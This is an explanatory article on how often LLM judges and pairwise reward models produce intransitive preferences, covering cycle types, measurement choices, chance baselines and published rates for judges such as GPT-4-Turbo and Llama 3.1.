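# How Often LLM Judges and Pairwise Reward Models Violate Transitivity

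## What is a preference cycle, and which comparators can produce one?

A preference cycle is a set of comparisons in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Statisticians have had a measure for such cycles since 1940. Language models that compare answers also produce them, at rates that differ widely between studies.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or to score a single answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. GPT-4 could therefore serve as a cheap substitute for human raters on open-ended questions, which have no answer key.

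Reward models do similar work, but developers train them for it, often on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two designs. A scalar reward model takes one answer and returns a number. A pairwise reward model takes two answers and returns the better one or, in some versions, the probability that one is better than the other. Here, "comparator" means anything that compares two answers, whether an LLM judge or a pairwise reward model.

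People use these verdicts to rank models, to pick the best of several samples, and to train. The AlpacaEval leaderboard is an example of the first: a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, and the win rate sets the rank. For picking among samples, comparing every pair gets expensive, and *GenSelect* (2025) mentions knockout tournaments as a cheaper substitute. In training, the model writes a batch of responses to a prompt and the verdicts become its reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs in the batch. Its *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) arranges the responses in a ring and compares each one only with the next, so that N responses cost N comparisons. (With more than three responses, the ring never completes a triad, so a three-way cycle among them would go unseen.)

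There are two common ways to get a verdict from a comparator. The first is to have it output a choice. The reward model in *ConsistRM* (2026) writes a critique and then a label for one of the two answers, with no option for a tie, while the pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues also allowed a tie. The second is to read the probability it gives each choice. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a short identifier, looked up how likely the judge was to output each identifier, and rescaled the two likelihoods to sum to one. Because an exact 0.5 almost never occurs, they treated anything within a "tie band" from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie.

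"Prefers" is shorthand in all of this. It means that the comparator's output names one answer or gives it the higher probability.

### Three ways for a triad to fail

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that this rule implies, among other things, that strict preference and indifference are also transitive.

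The smallest place where it can fail is a triad: three answers to the same question, with the three verdicts among them.

| Triad | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | A wins | B wins | A wins |
| Strict cycle | A wins | B wins | C wins |
| Mixed violation | A wins | B wins | tie |
| Inequality violation | tie | tie | A wins |

Up to relabelling the answers, a triad can violate transitivity in only three ways, each with a different number of ties. A triad with no ties is either a proper ranking or a strict cycle. A triad with one tie is a mixed violation if the third answer beats one of the tied answers and loses to the other; otherwise it is transitive. A triad with two ties and a win is always an inequality violation, and a triad with three ties is always transitive.

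If every pair has a verdict, checking triads is also enough to detect any intransitivity. Singh and Davidov (2026) note in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that when transitivity holds in every triad, the whole set can be ranked, possibly with ties.

No ranking can be consistent with every verdict in a strict cycle, because whichever answer is ranked first has lost to one of the others. The winner of a knockout then depends on the draw. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, then C wins when A and B meet first, but A wins when B and C meet first. Similarly, the choice of baseline can change the order of a leaderboard that uses a fixed baseline.

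A judge can make sensible choices and still produce a preference cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 only because of the red ball, box 2 to box 3 only because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only because of the blue ball. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a strict cycle because a different property decides each pair. Answers to a question can differ in the same way, for example in accuracy, clarity and tone. Xu and colleagues suspect that something like this happens inside LLM judges when answers are close in quality, but they have not isolated the effect.

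The encyclopedia also gives a more everyday example of an inequality violation, in which 1,000 cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so every neighbouring pair is a tie, but the first and last cups taste clearly different.

### Fixed scores cannot make a strict cycle

Write r(A) for the number that a scalar reward model gives to answer A. The proof takes two lines:

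1. If r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C), because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.
2. A strict cycle would also need r(C) > r(A), which contradicts line 1.

The proof applies only if each answer's score stays fixed across comparisons. If an LLM judge rescores answers for every comparison, with some randomness in its output, A might get a 4 when compared with B and a 3 when compared with C. The proof also doesn't apply when an answer's score depends on the answer it is compared with. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, but it produces both scores after reading both responses, so the proof doesn't cover it.

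Most scalar reward models come with a rule for turning scores into probabilities, the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a strength $s_i$, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5. The formula makes the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case, so the odds of A beating C are 49 to 9, and A should win about 84% of the time. The model therefore constrains the size of a preference as well as its direction. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) classes this as strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that A's chance of beating C is at least as high as both A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C. This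 guarantee applies to the probabilities, so verdicts drawn at random from them can still form cycles by chance.

A pairwise comparator can produce a cycle because it compares A with B, B with C, and A with C in separate runs, and nothing in its design forces the third verdict to be consistent with the first two.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference model that can produce a cycle. It represents each answer as a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version, the vectors are arrows in a plane, and for arrows of length one, the score for i over j is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from i's arrow to j's. If A points at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, the scores for A over B, B over C and C over A are all about 0.87. With 0.87 in place of the strength difference in the formula above, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with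 a probability of about 70%.

If the tips of the arrows must all lie on one horizontal line above the origin, with lengths free to vary, the arrows can no longer go all the way round, so they can't form a cycle. This restricted model is exactly the Bradley-Terry model.

This model's score for B over A is also exactly the negative of its score for A over B, so the order in which the answers appear can't affect which one it prefers, but its preferences can still form a cycle. A comparator can therefore pass every test of order sensitivity and still violate transitivity.

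Scalar scores do not prevent every violation, though. Suppose three answers have Bradley-Terry strengths of 0.16, 0.08 and 0. The first beats the second with probability 0.52, the second beats the third with probability 0.52, and the first beats the third with probability 0.54. Under the tie band of Xu and colleagues, the first two comparisons are ties and the third is a win, which is an inequality violation. The scores are perfectly ordered, so the violation comes entirely from calling small differences ties.

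Strict cycles and mixed violations remain impossible under this rule, because if A leads B and B leads C, each by more than the threshold, then A leads C by even more. Whoever runs the study chooses the threshold. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves it adjustable, with a default of zero. At zero, only identical scores tie, so a scalar reward model with fixed scores has no violations of any kind.

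### Order swapping turns flips into ties

When a comparator reads two answers together, their order often changes its verdict. For each test question, Zheng and colleagues sampled two similar answers from the same model and showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 for only 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first for 75% of the pairs. The pairs were hard to judge, and even people couldn't tell some of them apart.

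Presentation order still affects the verdicts of newer models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 1,120 pairs in both orders and found that swapping the order changed the preference in 25% of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% with Llama 3 8B. These figures include changes between a win and a tie. A judge can also favour the second position. In 794 of the 908 summary comparisons that *BayesJudge* (2026) classes as biased, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders. It picked whichever came first in only one.

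The standard remedy is order swapping, which means running the comparison twice, once in each order, and combining the results. If the judge picks the first answer both times, it has chosen A once and B once, which is an order flip. Zheng and colleagues declare a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, so they record an order flip as a tie. Wang and colleagues also record it as a tie in their baseline procedure.

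Xu and colleagues average the two probabilities instead, which can give a different result. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The first method records a tie because the preferred answer changes with the order, while averaging gives 0.65, a win for A. The same two outputs can therefore make a triad transitive under one method and intransitive under the other.

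Order swapping also creates a new route to inequality violations. Imagine that A is clearly better than C and that B lies in between. The judge picks A over C in both orders, but it flips on A against B and on B against C. Those two flips become ties, and the triad now counts as a violation, although the judge never ranked C above A. Whether to hold that against the judge is debatable. I̶t̶s̶

### Cycles among answers and cycles among models

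All the verdicts so far compare answers to one question. A leaderboard uses averages over many questions. A cycle among those averages is different from a cycle among answers to one question, and neither implies the other.

A judge whose verdicts are transitive on every question can still produce a strict cycle among models when its verdicts are combined across questions. For example, a judge might rank three models' answers A, B, C on the first question, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Model A then beats model B on two of the three questions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, with questions in place of voters. Even a scalar reward model can produce such a cycle if someone counts wins instead of averaging scores.

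Xu and colleagues compared 20 models on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Some individual triads violated transitivity, but with order swapping and two calls per order, the models' average win rates contained no strict cycle. They suggest that a large majority of transitive triads outweighed the few violations. When they kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

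The averages also showed a milder inconsistency that counting cycles would not detect. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. By the Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo should then have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

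## How are transitivity violations counted, and what would chance produce?

Suppose a judge compares seven answers to one question, numbered 1 to 7 from best to worst. It calls neighbouring answers tied and prefers the better answer in every other pair. These verdicts look reasonable and contain no strict cycle, but their violation rate is 0%, 14%, 46% or 100%, depending on the measure.

A second judge helps show how the measures differ. It never declares a tie, and it follows the order from 1 to 7 in every pair except one, where it prefers answer 7 to answer 1. Below, the first judge is the "tying judge" and the second is the "upset judge".

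### Violations per triad

For a question with n answers, the per-triad rate is

$$p = \frac{\text{number of violating triads}}{\binom{n}{3}}, \qquad \binom{n}{3} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

Seven answers make 35 triads. The tying judge violates transitivity in the five triads of consecutive answers. For example, it ties 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but prefers 1 to 3. The upset judge also violates transitivity in five triads, the ones that contain both 1 and 7. All five are strict cycles, such as 1 beats 4, 4 beats 7, and 7 beats 1. Both judges therefore have a per-triad rate of 5/35, or 14%, when every kind of violation counts, but the tying judge's rate falls to zero when only strict cycles count.

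Studies differ on which violations to include. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, count only strict cycles. Their judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triads per document, and the reported rate is an average over the documents. Xu and colleagues count all three kinds of violation. They fix three models at a time, so each question supplies one triad, and their rate is the share of questions on which that triad violates transitivity.

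A study can estimate the per-triad rate without a verdict on every pair. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that rank emergency patients and homeless households by urgency, where comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. If a study picks each pair at random with probability q, it obtains all three verdicts for a share q³ of the triads, on average. The share of cycles among these triads is an unbiased estimate of the full rate. Judging half the pairs completes about an eighth of the triads, which is still a lot when n is large.

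### Sets that contain a violation

Gupta and Kumar also report the share of questions with at least one violating triad. This share is always at least as high as the per-triad rate, and usually much higher. It grows with the number of answers per question because more triads mean more chances for a violation. By this measure, the question above counts as a failure for both judges.

Wang and colleagues use something in between. They take every subset of k answers, with k equal to 4 or 5, and compute

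$$\text{NTR}_k = \frac{V_k}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $V_k$ is the number of subsets that contain a violation. All three kinds count, although the paper has only two names for them: its "circular" type covers both strict cycles and mixed violations.

For the tying judge, each of the five violating triads fits into four different four-answer subsets, which makes 20. The four runs of consecutive answers, such as 1-2-3-4, each contain two violating triads, so they are counted twice. Removing the duplicates leaves 16 of 35 subsets (46%) with a violation. With five-answer subsets, it is 18 of 21 (86%). For the upset judge, a subset contains a violation only if it includes both 1 and 7, which gives 10 of 35 four-answer subsets (29%) and 10 of 21 five-answer subsets (48%).

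Wang and colleagues say that larger subsets capture higher-order cycles, and that triads alone were too few to tell models apart. The first reason is weak because their definition flags a subset only if some triad inside it fails, so checking triads would find the same violations. A larger subset is more likely to contain a failing triad, so the ratio rises with k even when the verdicts stay the same.

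### Answers caught in a tangle

Pokharel and colleagues mention that some work on LLM judges measures intransitivity with strongly connected components, a concept from graph theory. In the graph, each answer is a point, and an arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser, or in both directions for a tie. A strongly connected component is a group of answers in which you can get from any answer to any other by following arrows, and to which no other answer can be added without breaking that property.

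A component counts as non-transitive only if it contains at least one win, because answers that all tie with each other also form a component but are consistent. The measure is the share of answers that lie in non-transitive components.

For the tying judge, the ties provide a path from 7 back up to 1, so all seven answers are in one component that contains wins, and the share is 100%. The upset judge also gets 100%, because the single arrow from 7 to 1 completes the loop.

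This makes the measure very sensitive to where an error falls. If 100 answers are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, every answer is in the component. Yet only 98 of the 161,700 triads, or 0.06%, are cycles. If answer 52 beat answer 50 instead, the component would hold just three answers. The share is a poor guide to how many verdicts conflict, but a better one to how much of the ranking the conflicts affect, since answers outside these components have a clear position relative to all the others.

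### The fewest changes that restore a ranking

The number of verdicts one would have to change to get a consistent ranking is closer to an error count. Feng and colleagues use this in SAGE, their test suite for judges. Write $y_{ij}$ for the verdict when answer i comes first and j second: 1 if i wins, −1 if j wins, 0 for a tie. For a candidate ranking O, which may include ties, write $p_{ij}$ for the verdict that O implies. The score for a question is

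$$\text{TOV} = \min_{O} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}(y_{ij} \neq p_{ij})$$

In words, it is the number of disagreements with whichever ranking fits best.

The count by pairs is the smallest number of pairs whose verdicts must change to give a proper ranking. It is one for the upset judge and three, out of 21, for the tying judge. Changing the tying judge's ties between 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7 into wins gives a ranking with three tied pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6) followed by 7 alone. Fewer than three changes can't work, because the triads 1-2-3, 3-4-5 and 5-6-7 all violate transitivity and share no pair, so each needs its own change.

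Feng and colleagues count the two presentation orders separately, so these figures double to 2 and 6 of 42 verdicts. Their score therefore combines intransitivity with inconsistency between the two orders. A ranking always implies opposite verdicts for the two orders, so every pair on which the judge gives inconsistent verdicts requires at least one change, even if nothing is intransitive. They also report the share of such pairs separately. Each question has six answers and therefore 15 pairs, so the number of changes per question is at least 15 times that share. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easier of SAGE's two answer sets, this minimum is 1.08 of the 1.09 changes per question, so intransitivity can account for almost none of the score.

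A judge that always picks the first answer needs 15 changes out of 30 on every SAGE question, but if a study records order flips as ties, the same judge ties every pair and never violates transitivity.

| Measure | Tying judge | Upset judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cycles per triad | 0% | 14% |
| All violations per triad | 14% | 14% |
| Four-answer subsets with a violation | 46% | 29% |
| Five-answer subsets with a violation | 86% | 48% |
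| Answers in a non-transitive component | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs to change | 3 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

### Soft deviation from Bradley-Terry

All of these measures ignore how strong a preference is. Xu and colleagues point out that if a judge is certain about A over B and B over C, the per-triad rate is the same whether the judge's probability for A over C is 0 or 0.49, although 0.49 is much closer to consistent. They therefore add a soft measure, which compares each probability with the one the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two pairs.

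The first step is to turn each probability into a quality gap, the logarithm of the odds:

$$s_{XY} = \ln \frac{P(X \text{ beats } Y)}{1 - P(X \text{ beats } Y)}$$

The gap between A and B should equal the gap between A and C minus the gap between B and C, so the prediction is

$$\hat{P}(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{AC} - s_{BC})}}$$

(The paper prints this exponent with the opposite sign, which would predict a loss for A whenever A is stronger. The sign used here matches the paper's own statement of the Bradley-Terry model.) The soft deviation is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they don't overlap.

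Here are five triads worked through with base-2 logarithms:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Outcome with the tie band | Soft deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | transitive | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | transitive | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | mixed violation | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | strict cycle | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | transitive | 0.19 |

The deviation behaves as intended in the first four rows but not in the last. There, the judge ranks A over B over C with near certainty and no contradictions, yet it gets a higher deviation than the mixed violation. This happens because A and B both beat C 99% of the time, so the model scores A and B equally and predicts 50% for that pair, where the judge gave 99%.

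The soft measure also penalises judges for being very confident. This probably affects real results, since Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities cluster near 1 when the models being compared differ a lot in quality. A high soft deviation is evidence that a judge's probabilities don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which is a weaker claim than that its preferences are intransitive.

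### What random verdicts would produce

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate that random guessing would produce. If each verdict is a fair coin flip with no ties, a triad has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. Two are strict cycles, one in each direction, so the baseline is 1/4. Gupta and Kumar mark this rate in their charts.

With ties, there are 27 patterns. Two are strict cycles. Six are mixed violations, because any of the three pairs can be the tie and the two wins can then run in either direction. Another six are inequality violations, since any of the three pairs can have the win and either answer can be the winner. If a win, a tie and a loss are equally likely, 14 of 27 patterns violate transitivity, or 52%. (Xu and colleagues also list 14 patterns, but two of theirs are transitive as printed, apparently because a win sign replaced a tie sign.)

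Real judges don't tie exactly a third of the time. If the chance of a tie is t, and wins and losses are equally likely otherwise, the baseline becomes

$$\frac{(1-t)^3}{4} + \frac{3t(1-t)^2}{2} + 3t^2(1-t)$$

The three terms are strict cycles, mixed violations and inequality violations. The total starts at 25% with no ties, peaks at about 60% when 55% of verdicts are ties, and falls to zero when every verdict is a tie.

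Order swapping changes where a guessing judge falls on this curve. If the judge flips a coin separately for each presentation order, its two verdicts conflict half the time, so a study that records these conflicts as ties will have a tie rate of one half.

| Random verdicts | Strict cycle | Mixed | Inequality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, no ties | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Win, tie and loss equally likely | 7% | 22% | 22% | 52% |
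| Coin flip in each order, flips become ties | 3% | 19% | 38% | 59% |

Adding order swapping thus raises the coin-flipping judge's overall violation rate from 25% to 59%, while its strict-cycle rate drops from 25% to 3%. With order swapping, a strict-cycle rate of 3% could look excellent next to the 25% baseline even if the judge were choosing at random.

For larger sets, it is easier to count the consistent patterns. Without ties, n answers have n! possible rankings, out of $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ patterns of verdicts. For four answers that is 24 of 64, so coin flips produce at least one violation 63% of the time, rising to 88% for five answers and 99.98% for eight. If a win, a tie and a loss are equally likely, the rates for four and five answers are 90% and 99%, which are natural baselines for the ratio of Wang and colleagues. *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads* (Harris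 and McShane, 2024) gives formulas for how many tie-free patterns have each number of strict cycles from 0 to 14, which can be used to calculate how unusual a given count would be under coin flips.

The other measures need their own chance baselines. If coin flips decide every comparison among seven answers, with no ties, all seven form a single non-transitive component about 80% of the time. In SAGE, a judge that flips a coin for every verdict contradicts itself on an average of 7.5 of the 15 pairs, so making its verdicts consistent takes at least 7.5 changes per question on average.

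### Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient

*On the method of paired comparisons* (Kendall and Babington Smith, 1940) introduces a statistic that compares the number of strict cycles with the largest number possible. It applies when every pair has a winner.

There is a shortcut for counting the cycles. A tie-free triad is transitive exactly when one of its answers beats both of the others. An answer with $s_i$ wins beats both members of $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ pairs, so adding this up over all answers gives the number of transitive triads, and the rest are cycles:

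$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

Under the upset judge, the seven answers have 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The sum is 10 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 30, which leaves 35 − 30 = 5 cycles, as before.

T is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible:

$$T_{\max} = \frac{n^3 - n}{24} \text{ for odd } n, \qquad T_{\max} = \frac{n^3 - 4n}{24} \text{ for even } n$$

The coefficient of consistency is then $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when the verdicts contain as many cycles as possible. Seven answers can form at most 14 cycles, so the upset judge gets 1 − 5/14, or 0.64.

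The maximum per-triad rate of strict cycles depends on the number of answers, n. For eight answers it is 20 of 56 triads, or 36%, and Pokharel and colleagues' formulas imply that it falls towards 25% as n grows. With many answers, coin flips therefore come close to the maximum, and a rate of 20% is about 80% of it. For large n, the coefficient is roughly 1 − 4p, where p is the per-triad rate.

With few answers, though, chance alone can produce a coefficient well above zero. If a coin flip decides each comparison, the average coefficient is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, which is 0.38 for seven answers and 0.30 for eight.

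The coefficient's original formula doesn't work when verdicts include ties. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, shows that four answers can contain at most two strict cycles, but that with ties all four of their triads can violate transitivity. In his example, answer 1 beats 2, answer 3 beats 4, and all other pairs tie, so each triad has one win and two ties. Counting all three kinds of violation in the original formula would give a coefficient of −1, so he derives a new maximum number of violations for verdicts with ties.

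Counting cycles also has limits as a statistical test. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that a version of the Kendall and Babington Smith test for graded comparisons had limited power to detect a poor fit. The paper attributes this to the test's reliance on separate triads. A method that pools information from all the comparisons did much better.

### Converting between triads and sets

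Since some studies report violations per triad and others per set, comparing them requires a conversion. If a set has m triads and each fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

A set of four answers has 4 triads, a set of five has 10, and a set of eight has 56. A per-triad rate of 4% therefore corresponds to a per-set rate of about 15% for sets of four, 34% for sets of five and 90% for sets of eight.

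The formula is approximate because triads don't fail independently. Each pair belongs to n − 2 triads, so one odd verdict can make several fail. For both judges in the seven-answer example, p is 14% and the formula predicts that 46% of four-answer subsets will contain a violation. That matches the tying judge's actual rate, since its violations are spread out. The upset judge's actual rate is only 29%, because its violations all involve the same pair.

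Violations also cluster by question, since some sets of answers are harder to tell apart than others. Clustering can make the formula overestimate how many sets contain a cycle, as Gupta and Kumar's results for the coherence of summaries show. Llama 3.1 70B had a per-triad rate of 0.8%. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one cycle in 36% of documents, close to the actual 33%. Mistral Small 3.1 had a rate of 4.1%, for which the formula predicts 90%, but only 50% of documents had a cycle.

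One document accounts for a good part of that gap. Its verdicts contained 17 cycles, about a quarter of the cycles Mistral Small produced across 30 documents. For a single document, coin flips would have averaged 14 cycles, and the maximum is 20.

Even if violations aren't independent across triads, the share of sets with a violation is at least the per-triad rate p and at most m times p. A 15% ratio over four-answer subsets could therefore come from a per-triad rate anywhere between 3.75% and 15%.

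## How often do LLM judges violate transitivity when comparing chatbot answers?

Two studies of chatbot answers provide estimates of how often judges violate transitivity per triad. In their main experiments, the stronger judges did so in roughly 2% to 9% of triads, counting all three kinds of violation, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in more than 20%. These rates depend heavily on the test setup. Within one of the papers, the same judge's rate went from about 2% to 18% when the questions, answers and prompts changed.

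### Three models at a time on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions drawn from five older test sets (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*). Xu and colleagues used existing answers to these instructions from four trios of models, some far apart in leaderboard win rate and some close together. The judge had to pick one answer, without declaring a tie or writing out its reasoning. The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order at temperature 0, then applied their averaging rule and tie band.

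| Models compared (leaderboard win rate) | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral 7B (14.7%) | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral 7B (14.7%) | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.5% | 20.9% |

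GPT-4-Turbo violates transitivity most often when all three models are close, at 8.5% of instructions (68), and its lowest rate is 4.0% (32). The sampling error on each rate is between one and two percentage points, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the 6.0% in between may not differ from either. Each rate comes from a single trio of models, so Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with every trio from their 20 models. Violations again peaked where the win rates were closest.

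GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no such pattern. Its violation rates of 21% to 23% are close to the 25% that coin flips produce, but that baseline assumes no ties, and GPT-3.5-Turbo tied many pairs. Its verdicts depended so heavily on presentation order that averaging the two orders put most of its probabilities near 0.5, which counts as a tie. A judge that tied 90% of pairs and guessed the rest would violate transitivity in about 26% of triads, so the measured rates are compatible with a judge that can barely tell these answers apart. Without the tie band, the rates drop to 2% or less.

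### Sets of four and five answers on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

Wang and colleagues combined the 80 questions of MT-Bench, which cover eight categories from writing to maths, with 500 harder user queries from Arena-Hard. The answers came from eleven models, ranging from Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o. The researchers balanced the data so that every quality level was equally common. This probably lowers the violation rate, because many pairs then have one obviously better answer.

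In this experiment, the judge wrote a short explanation and then named a winner or declared a tie. It judged each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. The temperature was 1.0, so some of the inconsistency may be sampling noise.

The last two columns below apply the conversion formula for independent triads to the published ratios.

| Judge | Four-answer subsets with a violation | Five-answer subsets with a violation | Implied per triad, from fours | Implied per triad, from fives |
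|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 37.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 54.7% | 9.3% | 7.6% |

All four judges violated transitivity far less often than they would have by guessing. A judge that chose at random in each presentation order would violate it in 94% of four-answer subsets under these rules.

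The per-triad rates estimated from the five-answer subsets are slightly lower than those from the four-answer subsets. This would happen if violations cluster, so the true per-triad rates are probably somewhat higher than the estimates in both columns.

A second experiment in the same paper reports rates for triads as well as four-answer subsets, so the two can be compared. It used 120 Arena-Hard questions, and the judges compared the answers separately on factuality, coherence and helpfulness. The published rates are averages over the three criteria.

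The formula underestimates the share of triads that violate transitivity by about a quarter for each of three models. Llama 3.1 70B violated transitivity in 44.7% of four-answer subsets, from which the formula estimates a rate of 13.8% per triad, but the measured rate was 18.3%. The estimate was 15.4% for Gemma 2 27B, compared with a measured 19.6%, and 12.9% for Qwen2.5 32B, compared with a measured 17.4%. Averaging over criteria would also lower the estimates, but the criteria would have to differ enormously to explain the whole gap. If the same correction held in the main experiment, the range there would be about 2.5% to 12% instead of 2% to 9%.

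That correction is small compared with the difference between the two experiments. Llama 3.1 70B violates transitivity in 18.3% of triads here, against perhaps 2% or 2.5% in the main experiment. No conversion can explain this gap, because Wang and colleagues measured the four-answer ratios directly in both experiments, and those were 44.7% here and 7.2% in the main experiment.

Several things changed at once: all the questions came from Arena-Hard, the answers came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT families, and the prompt asked about one criterion at a time. The paper doesn't separate the effects of these changes. One plausible guess is that narrow criteria produce more ties, since two answers with no factual errors are hard to separate on factuality, and ties make inequality violations possible. Whatever the cause, a violation rate depends on the prompt and the answers, not only on the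 judge.

### Why 68% for Qwen2.5-Max is a different kind of number

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a small judge trained on a large judge's verdicts picks up its inconsistencies. They report non-transitivity of 68% for the large judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, before any filtering of its verdicts.

They also used AlpacaEval, with answers from seven models to each question. The judge, run at temperature 0, saw each pair of answers in both orders and explained its reasoning before picking a winner. When swapping the order changed the verdict, they drew a two-way arrow between the two answers in the graph of verdicts. The 68% figure is the share of answers in a non-transitive component, averaged over AlpacaEval's five parts, which range from 64% to 75%.

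Smaller judges had similar or higher figures, with 70% for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for Qwen2.5 7B. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found violations in 20% of four-answer subsets. The choice of measure is a large reason for the gap between 20% and 70%, though the questions, answers and prompts also differed. A judge that flipped a coin in each order would put all seven answers in a single component on 99.7% of questions.

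The 68% doesn't determine the per-triad rate, which also depends on which answers the conflicting verdicts connect. It only limits that rate to a very wide range.

A non-transitive component of s answers must contain at least s − 2 triads that violate transitivity. Separate groups of three, with one violation each, therefore put many answers into components with the fewest violations. If every question followed this pattern, 68% of answers could be in components while only about 4.5% of triads violated transitivity.

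At the high end, the per-triad rate would be about 64%. This assumes that on 68% of questions all seven answers were in one component and 33 of the 35 triads were violations, the most possible, while the other questions had no violations. Seven answers can reach 33 if, for example, three form a strict cycle, the other four contain two strict cycles, and every pair across the two groups is tied.

The same 68% could also occur without any strict cycles, since order flips alone can create the two-way arrows that hold a component together. Yu and colleagues have released their data, so someone could count the triads directly.

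### The three studies side by side

Where the table gives a range for Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the lower figure comes from applying the formula to subsets of four answers. The upper figure adds the correction from the 120-question check.

| Study | Judge | What the study reports | Violations per triad, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | triads | 4.0–8.5% |
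| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | triads | 20.9–22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, main experiment | Llama 3.1 70B | subsets of four and five | about 2–2.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, main experiment | GPT-4o | subsets of four and five | about 3–4% |
| Wang and colleagues, main experiment | Llama 3.1 8B | subsets of four and five | about 5.5–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, main experiment | Llama 3.2 3B | subsets of four and five | about 9–12.5% |
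| Wang and colleagues, 120 questions | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2.5 32B | triads and subsets of four | 17.4–19.6% |
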